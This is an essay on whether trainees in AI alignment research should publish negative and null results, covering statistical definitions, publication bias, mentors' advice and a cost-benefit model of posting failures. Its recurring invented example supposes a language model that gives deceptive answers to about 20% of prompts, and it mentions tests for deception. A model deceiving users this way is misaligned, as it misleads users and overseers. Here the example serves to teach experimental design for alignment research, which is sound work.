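# Posting negative and null results from early-career alignment experiments

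## What counts as a negative or null result in alignment research?

A null result is the outcome of a test that did not detect the effect the researcher expected, whatever the reason. A negative result is stronger because it provides good evidence that the effect is absent or too small to matter, or that a new method does no better than a simpler one. Researchers often use the terms interchangeably, and in conversation they tend to describe both as "it didn't work". The difference matters a good deal when a beginner posts the result of a short experiment online for strangers to read.

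Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to find out when they do not. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train language models in different ways, examine their internal computations, or build tests for behaviour such as deception. Trainees are people doing their first such projects, either independently or in a mentored programme.

One such programme is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security), which says it has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021 (MATS, 2026). The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks. According to MATS, each fellow works on a research project, meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, usually submits a research plan midway and presents the work at a symposium at the end. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Some arrive with little background, and MATS (2026) welcomes technical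 researchers who have never worked in machine learning in its call for the cohort that starts in January 2027. Fellows normally drop some ideas along the way. Those who work with mentors from the AI company Anthropic get about a week to try out projects before they choose one, and MATS lists a willingness to abandon initial ideas among the traits of successful fellows.

Much of what trainees write appears first on LessWrong, a public discussion site, and on the Alignment Forum, a more selective site that the same team runs. The Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* argues for a forum over journals and conferences because posts go up immediately, readers judge their quality in public, and newcomers find the field's work in one place. A newcomer's submission to the Forum appears on LessWrong straight away, while the Forum takes up to three days to accept or reject it. Under the LessWrong post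 *Publish or perish*, one commenter who had moved from neuroscience called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown". But Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel point out in *An alignment journal coming soon* that forums generally avoid the delays of formal review by giving up quality certification. For a failed experiment, this means that nobody has to check before publication whether the test could have found the effect.

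### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a trainee suspects that a new training method will make a language model less deceptive. With standard training, the model gives deceptive answers to about 20% of test prompts, and the trainee hopes the new method will lower this to 10%. The trainee trains a second copy of the model with the new method, tests each model on 100 prompts, and finds no significant difference in the number of deceptive answers.

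Statistical significance is judged against a null hypothesis, the default assumption being tested. Here the assumption is that the new method makes no difference to how often the model deceives. Even two models with identical tendencies would rarely deceive on exactly the same number of 100 prompts, so the test measures how surprising the observed gap would be if it were due to luck alone. If it would be very surprising, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the difference significant. Otherwise they fail to reject the null hypothesis, which is weaker than showing it to be true. The trainee's data are compatible with a useless method, but they may also be compatible with one that halves deception.

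How much readers can learn from a failure to reject depends largely on statistical power, the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Power rises with the number of prompts, since luck tends to average out over a larger sample, and with the size of the effect. A fall from 20% to almost nothing would be much easier to detect than a fall to 10%. With only 100 prompts for each model, the trainee could easily miss the effect they were looking for.

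A baseline is the simpler, established method that a researcher compares a new one against. The trainee's baseline is standard training. A more demanding baseline would be standard training plus a sentence in the prompt telling the model to be honest, since anyone can easily add one.

A positive control is a case already known to work, which the researcher runs through the same procedure to check that the procedure can detect success. The trainee could use the same prompts and scoring on a third model that earlier research has shown to deceive far less often. If it also came out at 20%, the measurement would almost certainly be at fault. But if the third model almost never deceives, a good score would show only that the procedure can detect a very large improvement, not that 100 prompts are enough to detect a smaller one.

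### Five meanings of "it didn't work"

Suppose first that the trainee had run a much more thorough experiment, with several thousand prompts, several separate training runs and a positive control that worked as expected. If the two models still deceived at almost the same rate, that would be a **negative result**, and readers could conclude with some confidence that this method does not halve deception in this model. It would also be a negative result if the new method reduced the rate to 10% but the sentence about honesty did too, because the method would then have a real effect but no advantage over the simpler alternative.

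Neither finding would refute the idea behind the method, because the method might still work on a larger model or with better training data. A refutation is evidence strong enough that a reasonable researcher would drop the idea itself, not only this version of it. To provide that evidence, someone would have to show that the reasonable variants also fail, or find a reason why they must.

Assuming everything functioned, the experiment as the trainee ran it gives an **inconclusive result**, meaning a null result from a test that could easily have missed a real effect. Another researcher planning to try the same method would learn from it to use more prompts, but would learn very little about whether to go ahead.

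In a **broken experiment**, the measurement had no bearing on the question. For example, the trainee's script may have loaded the original model both times, so that all 200 answers came from the same model. A null result was almost inevitable, however good the method was. Or the software that marks answers as deceptive may have been unreliable and labelled most evasions as honest. Poor tuning is a borderline case. If the trainee set the training so weakly that it barely changed the model, the code worked as written, but the experiment did not test the method fairly.

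A broken experiment and an inconclusive one can look the same in a write-up, because both can produce two similar percentages. If the trainee ran the faulty script on 10,000 prompts, the two rates would agree very closely, and the write-up would look like a solid negative result. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't fix bugs, so a positive control is worth having even in a large experiment.

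Strictly speaking, a **project abandoned before any test** has no null result to report. For example, a trainee might spend three weeks trying to get a new method to run, use up the computing budget and move to something else on a mentor's advice before comparing any rates of deception. A note on what went wrong might still help the next person budget their time, but it would not be evidence about whether the method reduces deception.

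The fifth kind is the **failed replication**. If another team had already published a fall from 20% to 10% and the trainee set out to reproduce it, the prompts, the counts and the lack of a significant difference could be exactly as before, but a reader would now have two results to reconcile. The published effect may have been a fluke, the trainee's test may have been too small to show it, or the trainee may have implemented the method differently. A failed replication can therefore be negative, inconclusive or broken, and it needs the same scrutiny as any other null result before anyone counts it against the earlier claim.

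Researchers do not always know which of these they have. In the title of a July 2022 post listed on LessWrong's *MATS Program* page, Garrett Baker wrote that information-theoretic analysis of models "may not lend much insight, but we may have been doing them wrong". The title describes a possible negative result, then a possible broken experiment.

"Negative" can also mean unwelcome, which causes confusion. *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results*, an essay on testing AI systems, counts a safety test that revealed unacceptable behaviour as a negative result. That is the opposite of a null result, because the test detected something.

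### A definition from machine learning

A more formal definition comes from machine learning, the wider field from which alignment research takes most of its methods. In *Position*, a paper that calls for publishing more negative results, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) start from what they regard as the field's usual null hypothesis, which is that a proposed method does not perform significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. A result is positive if researchers can reject this hypothesis and negative if they cannot.

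The definition is easy to apply and suits a field that mostly compares methods by their scores. If deception rates replace accuracy, the trainee in the invented example has a negative result. But the result would count as negative whether the trainee used 100 prompts or 10,000, and whether the script worked or was faulty. It would count as negative even if the new method had doubled the rate of deception, because a method that makes things worse is also not significantly better. Only the abandoned project is excluded, because it included no test. The definition is also an awkward fit for alignment research that asks whether a claim about a model's inner workings is true, since there may be no rival method to beat.

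Karl and colleagues separate results about new methods from results about existing ones, and they put failed replications in the second group. They observe that researchers regard this second group more highly. Their best-known example is a 1994 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues on why recurrent neural networks, an early design for handling sequences, had trouble learning. A later design was built to fix this problem. The 1994 paper analysed the cause of the failure, which goes well beyond failing to reject a null hypothesis.

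Karl and colleagues consider the objection that a negative result may only reflect poor tuning or faulty code. They reply that positive results can be just as misleading, and that the remedy in both cases is careful experiments and healthy peer review. They also say that a negative result can have value if the design was sound and the experiment was "capable of sufficient discrimination to produce confident results". That condition is mainly what separates a negative result from an inconclusive or broken one, but it is not part of their definition. Elsewhere they blur the distinction by arguing that once someone has published a failure, others will leave the idea alone "because they know it will not work". Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not by itself show that an idea will not work.

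The reply about peer review is also less reassuring for a trainee's forum post, which no one reviews before it goes up. Bugs also probably don't affect positive and negative results equally. Some create false successes, but many prevent a method from doing anything, and Karl and colleagues themselves associate implementation errors more with negative results.

### Publication bias and the dispute over posting

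Publication bias is the tendency to write up or accept results because they are positive. The statistician Theodore Sterling drew attention to it in 1959, and in 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal popularized the image of a "file drawer" where researchers leave studies that found nothing. Journals are only partly responsible. Many researchers never submit a null result because they assume they made a mistake, lose interest, or expect that nobody else will care.

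Publication bias distorts what readers believe even if every published paper is honest. Suppose twenty trainees independently test a training method that has no effect. At the usual threshold for significance, about one of them will see an improvement by chance. If only that trainee posts, the public record will consist of a single success.

It is uncertain how badly publication bias affects alignment research, since failures that nobody writes up are hard to count. The forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* treats the bias as a problem that the AI safety community already has. An organiser of the journal that MacKinlay and Riedel announced was more doubtful when a reader raised the subject. The organiser expected foundational and conceptual work to suffer less from the bias than experimental psychology does, and asked to hear more from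 anyone who thought the alignment literature had a serious problem. That expectation does not cover trainees' experiments, which are often short and empirical.

People who want trainees to post their failures argue that silence leaves others to repeat the same attempts. Karl and colleagues compare a field without published failures to a learning algorithm that never receives negative feedback, and say that published failures give readers who still believe in an idea a better starting point. However, the post on pre-registration, which lists arguments on both sides, says that a past failure with a technique "provides close to no evidence" if the reader doubts the researchers' competence, and that writing up and reviewing such work takes time away from other things. Worse, readers might treat the failure as evidence, and a good idea could lose support because a trainee tested only 100 prompts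 or used a faulty script. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether trainees' experiments usually fail because of the idea or the execution, and whether readers could tell which from the write-up.

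## What do mentors tell newcomers to do with failed experiments?

Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the most explicit encouragement to share failures. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model as it produces an answer. Nanda has mentored about 50 junior researchers and writes long guides for people entering the field. One guide for complete newcomers, last updated in September 2025, describes beginners who seize on weak evidence for a positive result because they think nothing else is worth sharing. Nanda considers a "well-analyzed" negative or inconclusive result much better than a poorly supported positive one. Nanda often thinks well of people who release nuanced negative results, and poorly of people who pretend their results are better than they are.

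Nanda's opinion matters to trainees partly because Nanda chooses some of them. For a MATS stream with an August 2025 application deadline, each applicant spent 12 to 20 hours on an interpretability problem and submitted a write-up. Nanda wanted to see evidence for and against a hypothesis, and said the ideal application would teach Nanda something new. An applicant could do that even if their hypothesis turned out to be false.

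But Nanda compares releasing an honest failure with releasing an inflated success. A trainee with a failed experiment usually faces a different choice, between writing it up and starting something else. Someone could agree with Nanda's ranking and still think most failures aren't worth an afternoon of writing.

Nanda's advice on writing papers, also from 2025, comes closer to addressing that choice. He counts a finding as new if a reader should assign different probabilities to claims they care about after seeing it. By this test, a negative result on a promising hypothesis is new, and so is a careful failed replication of a popular paper. MAIA, an AI alignment group at MIT, recommends this advice to the fellows on its introductory course.

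Nanda concedes that many reviewers and researchers behave as if they disagree. Karl and colleagues similarly complain that machine learning papers on new methods are often judged mainly by how well the method performs on selected problems. The journal announced in *An alignment journal coming soon* is unlikely to change this soon for trainees. One organiser told readers that the journal does not yet plan to accept replications of empirical work. In reply to another reader, an organiser thought that accepting papers based on their experimental setup, before the results are known, was probably a low priority given the resources it would take.

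### The conditions Nanda attaches

In the same discussion of novelty, Nanda says it could be interesting to hear that a method almost everyone expected to work had failed. However, projects also fail because the researcher was incompetent or unlucky, so Nanda finds it difficult to conclude much from a failure without evidence of competence. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* raises nearly the same objection to a public registry of failures.

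The condition is hard for beginners to meet. An established researcher's earlier work gives readers some reason to trust a failure, but a trainee on a first project has no such record, so the evidence of competence has to come from the write-up. Nanda's general advice on papers, which might apply here, is that researchers should repeat their critical experiments by a different route where possible, check at least three quarters of the experiments they mention, and note the ways a reader might conclude too much from the work. These checks could easily take longer than a failed three-day experiment did.

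Nanda's guide for newcomers recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. Nanda tells trainees not to worry about public output during those weeks, though a write-up is a bonus if they find something interesting. After every project, they should spend at least an hour on a post-mortem covering what they tried, which mistakes they made and what they would do differently. If two or three approaches to a problem turn out to be dead ends, it is fine to pick another problem.

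A trainee who followed this schedule might finish two to twenty small projects and would post nothing publicly about most of them. The invented deception experiment would probably go unposted too. Its author would spend an hour writing private notes and move on.

When projects get longer, Nanda has trainees work in sprints of one or two weeks and decide after each whether to continue. The default is to drop the project unless it looks truly promising. Nanda also starts to heavily encourage public write-ups at this stage, partly because public research is the best credential for someone seeking a job or a mentor, although a private document shared with friends is an acceptable start. Each sprint also ends with a post-mortem of an hour or two to help the trainee learn, but Nanda does not ask trainees to publish it.

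So the two guides conflict less than they may seem to. A private post-mortem is useful to a researcher who already knows how carefully they worked, but an account written for strangers has to explain how carefully the work was done.

### What other mentors and programmes reward

Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who has supervised MATS trainees, is just as relaxed about failure but doesn't similarly encourage people to publish it. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (February 2024), Perez tells collaborators that "every experiment is a win" so long as they are learning about the problem. Perez thinks this attitude is more accurate than hoping each experiment will succeed, and easier to sustain. If a project is yielding less and less, Perez is happy for people to switch to another.

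The same guide gives rough weights for what makes a good collaborator. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, including 25 points for the ability to make things work at all. Perez describes someone who does this well as able to make a number go up when they try to. Communicating ideas clearly, mostly in Slack messages and meetings, counts for 5%. Perez says the weights vary from person to person, but they give a junior collaborator more reason to try the next idea than to write about the last one.

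Perez expects many ideas to fail and says the fifth or twentieth on a list may be the first that works. Perez records the earlier ones in a running document for weekly meetings and does not spend long polishing it. Sharing results with outsiders usually means writing a paper, which Perez says takes two to four weeks or more, partly because writing reveals missing experiments. Perez also likes experiments to finish overnight so that the results can shape the next day's work. A trainee who spent three weeks on a paper about a failed method might therefore give up about twenty rounds of experiments. A forum post can be much quicker, so this argument is weaker against short notes.

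One commenter on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* was more pessimistic about learning from failures. They thought it hard, perhaps impossible, to falsify an abstract idea in deep learning by experiment, and wrote that failing to get one idea to work yields little knowledge that generalises. They advised researchers to try many distinct approaches until they find an insight that does generalise. This pessimism seems right when researchers report only that something did not work, but less so when they find out why, as Bengio and colleagues did in 1994 for recurrent neural networks.

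Training programmes mostly advertise what their participants produce. In its call for early 2027, LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in London, describes itself as built for research output. Its teams of three or four take a project from a research question to a submitted paper, and it mentions recent publications at workshops of the main machine learning conferences. SPAR, which pairs mentees with mentors on research projects, told applicants for spring 2026 that concrete work is a strong signal for future opportunities, and it listed conference papers and cash prizes among past participants' achievements.

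A team could meet these goals with a negative result. But if Nanda is right about reviewers, a team with 13 weeks and a paper to submit has a reason to choose a project that is likely to work, or to do what Nanda warns beginners against and present an ambiguous result favourably.

In a retrospective on its April to July 2024 extension phase, MATS reported that 75% of scholars had published results in some form, counting forum posts and code as well as papers. The figure does not separate positive results from negative ones. The remaining quarter may have had failed experiments, or they may have needed more time, since research often takes longer than four months.

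AI Safety Camp runs projects with a fixed beginning and end. In its proposal template, it has project leads state what they will have produced by the end, such as a paper, blog post or code repository, and how they will share the outcome. Because leads write this before they know the results, one who promises a blog post has at least a weak obligation to write it even if the experiments fail.

The template also includes a question about whether a project could do harm, for instance by spreading dangerous information. Some people in the alignment community oppose casual publication because they worry that interpretability research, among other work, helps developers build more capable systems before anyone can make them safe. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* adds that a registry might draw attention to hazardous research, or leave conspicuous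 gaps if it omitted that research. The author suspects this argument is too broad, because it would make any clear picture of the field look harmful. These objections concern sensitive work, whether it succeeded or failed, and would rarely apply to a beginner's null result.

### How readers have responded

The person who proposed the registry came to think it was not a very good idea, given its costs and its chances of success. They were more hopeful about cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results, or higher-status researchers publicly arguing that people should publish them. Nanda does this in the guides, and Nanda's team has also published its own failures.

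In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team released short pieces that it thought would interest other researchers but that did not meet its bar for a paper. They included negative results, replications and more promising work. Many concerned sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. For example, the team found that a training technique proposed by researchers at Anthropic did worse than the existing one. A modified version was competitive, but the team still saw no compelling reason to switch.

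The team stated its confidence in each result where it could, and said it expected to be wrong about at least some of them. It asked readers to treat the pieces like ideas a colleague shares at a lab meeting, not like polished research the team would stake its reputation on. A trainee could easily copy this format, and probably should, but would lack the team's record, which lets readers assume the experiments were competent even when the write-up is short.

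A second update, in March 2025, reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and announced that the team would give research on them lower priority. LessWrong curated the post, meaning the site selected it for special attention. The curator praised the combination of negative results and a deeper change of mind in response, and said the authors seemed well calibrated about how far to change their minds. The curator would already have been keen to promote the post without that calibration. Sam Marks, a researcher, disagreed with part of the team's interpretation but called the negative experiments valuable and was grateful for them.

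Votes on LessWrong give a rough idea of readers' interest in a post. In April 2025, Nanda's profile page showed 107 points for the second update. A post from earlier in March, about related experiments with sparse autoencoders, had 30 points and no comments. Nanda's essay on why good researchers can be poor strategists, published four days before the update, had 288. Readers evidently did not mark down the negative results, but their votes may reflect the authors' reputation or the importance of the topic rather than the appeal of the findings. Votes are also a poor guide to whether a result is sound. One researcher who was trying to replicate well-received safety papers reported that a paper with over 100 points on LessWrong was mostly false.

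How people respond to a beginner's failed experiments is more relevant to trainees, though there is less evidence about it. In June 2025 an independent researcher on a sabbatical to learn AI safety posted *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, a short account of three projects that had mostly failed. One reader strongly upvoted it, wrote that failures are very common and that people should post more about them, and discussed the projects in some detail. The reader also offered to introduce the author to people and programmes that might support future work. The author had not expected anyone to read the projects in such depth, and mentioned having since joined MATS. The post can't be credited with that, because at least one of the projects seems to have been an application to Nanda's stream, and the selection may have rested on the work itself.

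The same reader complained that the projects did not seem much like failures, because each had a write-up and code, and most failed projects don't get that far. The reader wanted to hear about the ones that had failed at an earlier stage, and about obvious blunders that might embarrass the author. In a later comment, the reader admitted to having taken only a quick look and having just noticed that the code for one project was in a private repository. Even this generous and interested reader had praised the projects for having code without trying to open all of it.

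### Whether the encouragement covers every failure

Nanda and this reader both want more failures made public, but of different kinds. Nanda praises well-analysed results because other researchers may use them to judge an idea. The reader of the failed projects post was thinking of newcomers, who tend to repeat the same mistakes at first. Some of these mistakes are well known, but the reader suggested that others are invisible to the experienced people best placed to fix them.

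The two purposes require different standards of evidence. If the trainee in the invented example discovers that the script loaded the original model twice, the result is worthless as a test of the training method but may be quite useful as a warning about an easily missed bug. Readers can benefit from the warning without trusting the trainee's competence, because they can check their own scripts.

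Nanda's encouragement explicitly covers inconclusive results, so a trainee does not need to have shown that the method fails. But they do need to have worked out why the test did not settle the question. "No significant difference on 100 prompts" is not enough by itself. It might be if the trainee also estimated how many prompts a better test would need.

That leaves many failures that nobody in particular is asking for, in which the trainee tried something for a few days, saw no effect and stopped without finding out why. Nanda would have the trainee hold a post-mortem and Perez would have them log the attempt, but neither asks them to post it. The case for making such accounts public would have to be that even a thin record stops other people from wasting time on the same attempt.

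## How much duplicated work does a posted failure save?

Suppose that an idea really is a dead end and a trainee has found this out. A public account then saves time whenever another team would have tried the idea, comes across the account first and decides not to. Against that, people spend time writing and reading it. So for a true dead end:

hours saved = (other teams who would try it) × (chance that a team finds and heeds the post) × (hours per attempt) − (hours spent writing and reading)

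Nobody knows the real values for a typical trainee's failure, so these numbers are only illustrative. If four other teams would try the idea, each has a 25% chance of finding and heeding the post, and an attempt takes 80 hours, then the post saves 4 × 0.25 × 80 = 80 hours on average. If the trainee spends 10 hours writing it and 200 people each spend three minutes reading it, writing and reading take 20 hours altogether, so the net saving is 60 hours.

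The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Example | Lower value | Net hours saved | Higher value | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other teams | 4 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 180 |
| Chance of finding and heeding | 25% | 5% | −4 | 50% | 140 |
| Hours per attempt | 80 | 16 | −4 | 240 | 220 |
| Hours of writing | 10 | 2 | 68 | 40 | 30 |
| Readers, at three minutes each | 200 | 50 | 67.5 | 1,000 | 20 |

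The first three inputs multiply together, so doubling any of them has the same effect. The chance that a team finds and heeds the post probably matters most in practice, because it could easily be close to zero and the author can influence it most. In this example, the post takes more time than it saves if that chance is below 6.25%. If half of teams look for earlier attempts, half of those find the post, and half of those believe it, the chance is 12.5% and the net saving falls to 20 hours.

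Posting saves less time when the failed project was short. The throwaway projects that Nanda recommends to newcomers typically take two days, and a ten-hour post about a two-day failure would lose time overall, even if four other teams were interested. A one-hour note that only people searching for the topic open would still save much more time than it takes.

The sum leaves out some things that reduce the saving. A post can't help teams that have already started, and in a fast-moving field many attempts overlap. Karl and colleagues mention GoogLeNet and VGG, two well-known image-recognition networks that separate groups developed at about the same time. Repeating a failure also has some value. A trainee who spends 80 hours on a dead end learns how to run experiments, and a second independent failure gives everyone more reason to believe the first. A post that persuades people to drop a good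 idea also causes a much larger loss.

Even when posting a failure saves more work than it takes, the trainee does the writing and other people get the benefit. Karl and colleagues cite an economic model by Bobtcheff and others (2021) in which competing researchers and society both do better when negative results are shared, provided the competition is not too fierce. Researchers racing for a patent would be better off keeping quiet. Two trainees competing for the same job may be somewhere in between.

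### How many failures go unwritten

The best evidence on unwritten failures comes from social science. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed up 221 survey experiments run between 2002 and 2012 through a single American programme. The programme had reviewed each proposal in advance, required adequate statistical power and used the same survey firm for nearly all the experiments. The failures and successes had passed the same review, which weakens the usual objection that unpublished studies may have been worse.

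About 22% of the experiments had null results, meaning that most or all of their hypotheses were unsupported. The researchers never wrote up 65% of these, and only 20% were published, compared with about 60% of the experiments with strong results. Among the studies that were written up, the strength of the results did not significantly affect whether they were published. So most of the loss happened before any editor or reviewer was involved.

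Franco and colleagues also received detailed emails from 26 researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen had given up because they thought a null result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. A reader of the literature would find only those successes, although the better tests had failed.

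Surveys of researchers in other fields have found similar results. In a 2022 survey in France covering chemistry, physics, engineering and environmental science, 81% of respondents had produced relevant negative results and 75% were willing to publish them, but only 12.5% had had the opportunity (summarised in Library Learning Space, 2024). The publisher Springer Nature surveyed over 11,000 researchers worldwide in 2024. Of those who had obtained null results, 68% had shared them in some form and 30% had submitted them to a journal. People who answer a survey about null results probably care about them more than most, so the true rates of sharing may be lower.

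These figures count missing write-ups, not repeated experiments. Springer Nature came closer to measuring repetition by asking researchers what they had done with other people's null results. In *The benefits of sharing null results*, part of its 2025 report on the survey, 27% said they had at some point changed planned research to avoid repeating a null result, and 13% said they had cancelled planned research. So researchers sometimes act on a published failure. But the percentages cover whole careers and every null result a person has ever read, and can't be used as the chance that a given team will act on a given post. They also imply that the usual response is to adjust a project rather than cancel it, which saves only some of its hours.

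Among 1,228 researchers who had published a null result in a journal, 28% said that publication had prevented duplicated work. An engineering researcher in Finland heard from someone who had cancelled a similar study because of the paper. A biologist in Switzerland learned after publishing that others had already tried the same kind of experiment and failed. Authors probably don't hear about most of the duplication they prevent, since people rarely write to say they decided against a study. After an American materials scientist published evidence that a line of research on removing sulphur from coal rested on false positives, work on it more or less stopped, and the paper received few citations because so few researchers were still working on the topic.

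Another respondent, an American professor of medicine, had relied on a common method that did not measure what it was supposed to, and on antibodies that were nearly useless. Both problems were mentioned only briefly, in two articles published years later. The respondent thought knowing earlier would have saved more than two years. Few trainees' alignment experiments could save anyone that much time, because most take days or weeks. Figures from laboratory science therefore tend to overstate the value of an alignment post.

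There doesn't seem to be a comparable count for machine learning, let alone for alignment. Karl and colleagues do not estimate how much work the field repeats, although they note that researchers were publishing over 4,000 papers a month in 2023. Bell and Kampman's *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) gives no estimate either, but it describes a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 67% of whom admitted to selective reporting, and says researchers could easily do the same in machine learning. A training programme could get a rough figure for alignment by asking former participants whether they later learned that someone else had already tried their failed project.

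### Cases from alignment

Without a count, the only evidence is individual cases. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* covers three projects by an independent researcher who posts as BorisTheBrave.

The first project followed up a published finding that language models add numbers using trigonometry, representing each number partly as a set of angles. BorisTheBrave tested whether models multiply by taking logarithms and then adding them in the same way. A direction in the model's internal activity tracked the logarithm of a number, but removing it had no significant effect, and there was no sign of the angles. The post gives reasons to think that multiplication works differently, for instance that networks of this type cannot easily compute logarithms. Others might well repeat this failure, since many readers of the original paper could think of the same extension.

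The second project studied how models memorise facts. Google DeepMind had already put considerable effort into this problem, and Nanda had told BorisTheBrave that it was "cursed". BorisTheBrave still trained small models to memorise random true-or-false statements, and found that they could store about two bits per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model). This later turned out to be a standard result.

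In one project, BorisTheBrave missed a published result and did not act on a private warning. More people posting their failures would not have helped with either. But a one-word warning is easy to ignore, and BorisTheBrave found a partial explanation of why the problem is so hard. The models exploit coincidences in the particular facts they have to memorise, so there may be no meaningful structure to find. Someone who hears the same warning today can read the reason for it, and would probably take it more seriously. BorisTheBrave had also started all the projects to learn, so the time was not wasted.

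In the third project, BorisTheBrave worked from an advance copy of a paper to test a new kind of sparse autoencoder that takes much less compute to train. A small change reduced one measure of error by 10%, but the features did not seem good enough to justify more work. A commenter linked to a recent comparison of the same method with ordinary sparse autoencoders on image-generating models. The commenter had helped to write it. The post therefore brought related work to its author, a benefit that the sum does not include.

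In a second case, the results were public but attracted little notice. In the discussion where Marks responded to Google DeepMind's March 2025 update, a member of a 2023 MATS team recalled comparing several ways to find a concept inside a language model, including linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. The team found that the probes classified text very well but mostly relied on spurious correlations, and that the directions the probes found could not be used to steer the model. Subtracting the average activity for one class of examples from the average for the other worked well for both classifying and steering.

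The team had written a LessWrong post, but the findings otherwise appeared only in one figure of a much larger paper. The team member thought the results should have received more attention and that a separate paper might have helped. It is hard to say how many hours a separate paper would have saved. The team had not tested sparse autoencoders, which were only just coming into use, so the figure could not have shown that simple methods would later compete with them. But researchers might have included a stronger baseline from the start. The case also shows why the chance of finding and heeding a post may be well below 25%. The post was public, yet by the team member's account the field was still rediscovering how important such baselines are.

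Marks gave several examples of that rediscovery. Researchers on separate projects had found that simple techniques, such as searching the training data by meaning or deleting gendered words from the text, did well on tasks where methods based on sparse autoencoders had first looked like the best available. The projects produced similar results on different tasks, and together these changed Marks's mind about interpretability in a way that one result might not have. Some work that looks duplicated helps a field become confident that a failure is general.

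### The argument for publishing less

De Winter and Happee (2013), in *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective*, used a simulation to argue against publishing all failures. They imagined researchers around the world repeating the same experiment with 50 participants, where the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations. They compared publishing every result with publishing a result only if it differs significantly from the average of everything published so far.

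When every result is published, the uncertainty in the average after K publications is 1/√(50K), or about 0.022 after 40. Under the selective rule, it was 0.017 after 40 publications, an accuracy that took 68 publications to reach when everything was published. The selective rule does well because it publishes the results that disagree with the current consensus, so each one shifts the average a lot. Individual papers are often badly wrong, but their errors tend to alternate in direction.

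The comparison depends on counting publications and ignoring unpublished studies. Researchers had to run about 704 studies on average to produce those 40 publications. Had they published all 704, the uncertainty would have been only 0.005. De Winter and Happee acknowledge this but prefer to count publications, because they think readers and reviewers will tolerate only so many papers on one question. They also found that the selective rule fails if researchers compare their results with zero instead of the current consensus, with the estimate settling about 0.10 too high. De Winter and Happee do not encourage selective publication, because many fields do not correct themselves as the simulation requires.

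van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014), in *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing*, reran the simulation and disagreed with the conclusion. They pointed out that a real scientist sees one literature, not the average of 5,000 simulated ones. Within a single literature, the selective rule produces results that contradict each other, and a standard analysis that allows for such variation gives an uncertainty of 0.051, more than twice as large as when everything appears.

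They then tried a case much closer to a trainee's dead end, in which the true effect is zero and researchers stop once the published studies together rule out even a small effect. When every study was published, this took about 4 studies. Under the selective rule, it took about 8 publications, and researchers had to run 114 studies to produce them. At the illustrative 80 hours per attempt, the extra 110 studies would take 8,800 hours.

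Each of the four studies, with 50 participants, would detect a small effect of 0.2 less than a third of the time, so a null result from one of them is inconclusive. Together they have enough data to test for an effect that size. This is a reason to post inconclusive results as well as negative ones, as long as the post includes the numbers needed to combine them.

Savings this large are unlikely in alignment, though. The simulated studies are all correct runs of the same experiment, and someone pools the results after each one. Trainees use different models, prompts and training methods, and hardly anyone pools their posts. Van Assen and colleagues say that more information is always better "as long as the information is unbiased", but broken experiments give biased information, and combining many of them doesn't fix that.

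A related model leads to the same qualification. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) models a scientific community that treats a claim as fact once enough evidence has accumulated in its favour. False claims were accepted less often as researchers published more of their negative results, and withholding results never helped. The paper also discusses an earlier model by McElreath and Smaldino, in which withholding results sometimes helped because readers saw only the number of positive results minus the number of negative ones. If experiments often miss real effects, false negatives can outnumber true positives, and it may be better to withhold some of the negative results. This advantage disappears if readers know how many results of each kind there are. Someone who skims LessWrong and comes away with the impression that "people tried that and it didn't work" is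 closer to the reader who sees only the difference.

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* notes that the principle that withholding evidence cannot help, on average, applies only when information takes no resources to use. Reading posts takes attention. If each of the 500 or so researchers who have been through MATS had posted ten failed mini-projects, spending three minutes on each of the 5,000 posts would take 250 hours. Nobody would do that, so as posts accumulated, each one would be less likely to be found and heeded. We therefore can't estimate the value of everyone posting everything by multiplying the 60 hours from the example by the number of failures.

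Economists have studied which results to publish when readers have limited attention. An appendix to *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) considers policymakers who keep the status quo unless a published study shows that a new programme works. If they can read only a few studies, the best rule is to publish results that are positive and large enough to change what they do, since a null result would leave the status quo in place. The resulting literature is biased, and readers have to correct for that. Frankel and Kasy analysed the problem more generally in 2022. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) describes their approach as valuing research for its effect on the decisions of an audience with limited attention, and therefore aiming to direct that attention to the most informative findings.

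Whether this is an argument against posting failures depends on what the audience would otherwise do. The policymakers would do nothing by default. Four teams about to try an idea would go ahead by default, so a convincing failure changes their plans, while another promising result might not. The failures most worth reading about are therefore those of ideas that still look attractive. The same reasoning counts against posting a failure that everyone expected, since nobody was going to try the idea anyway. Karl and colleagues similarly say there is little point in publishing a predictable negative result.

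### When attempts become cheap

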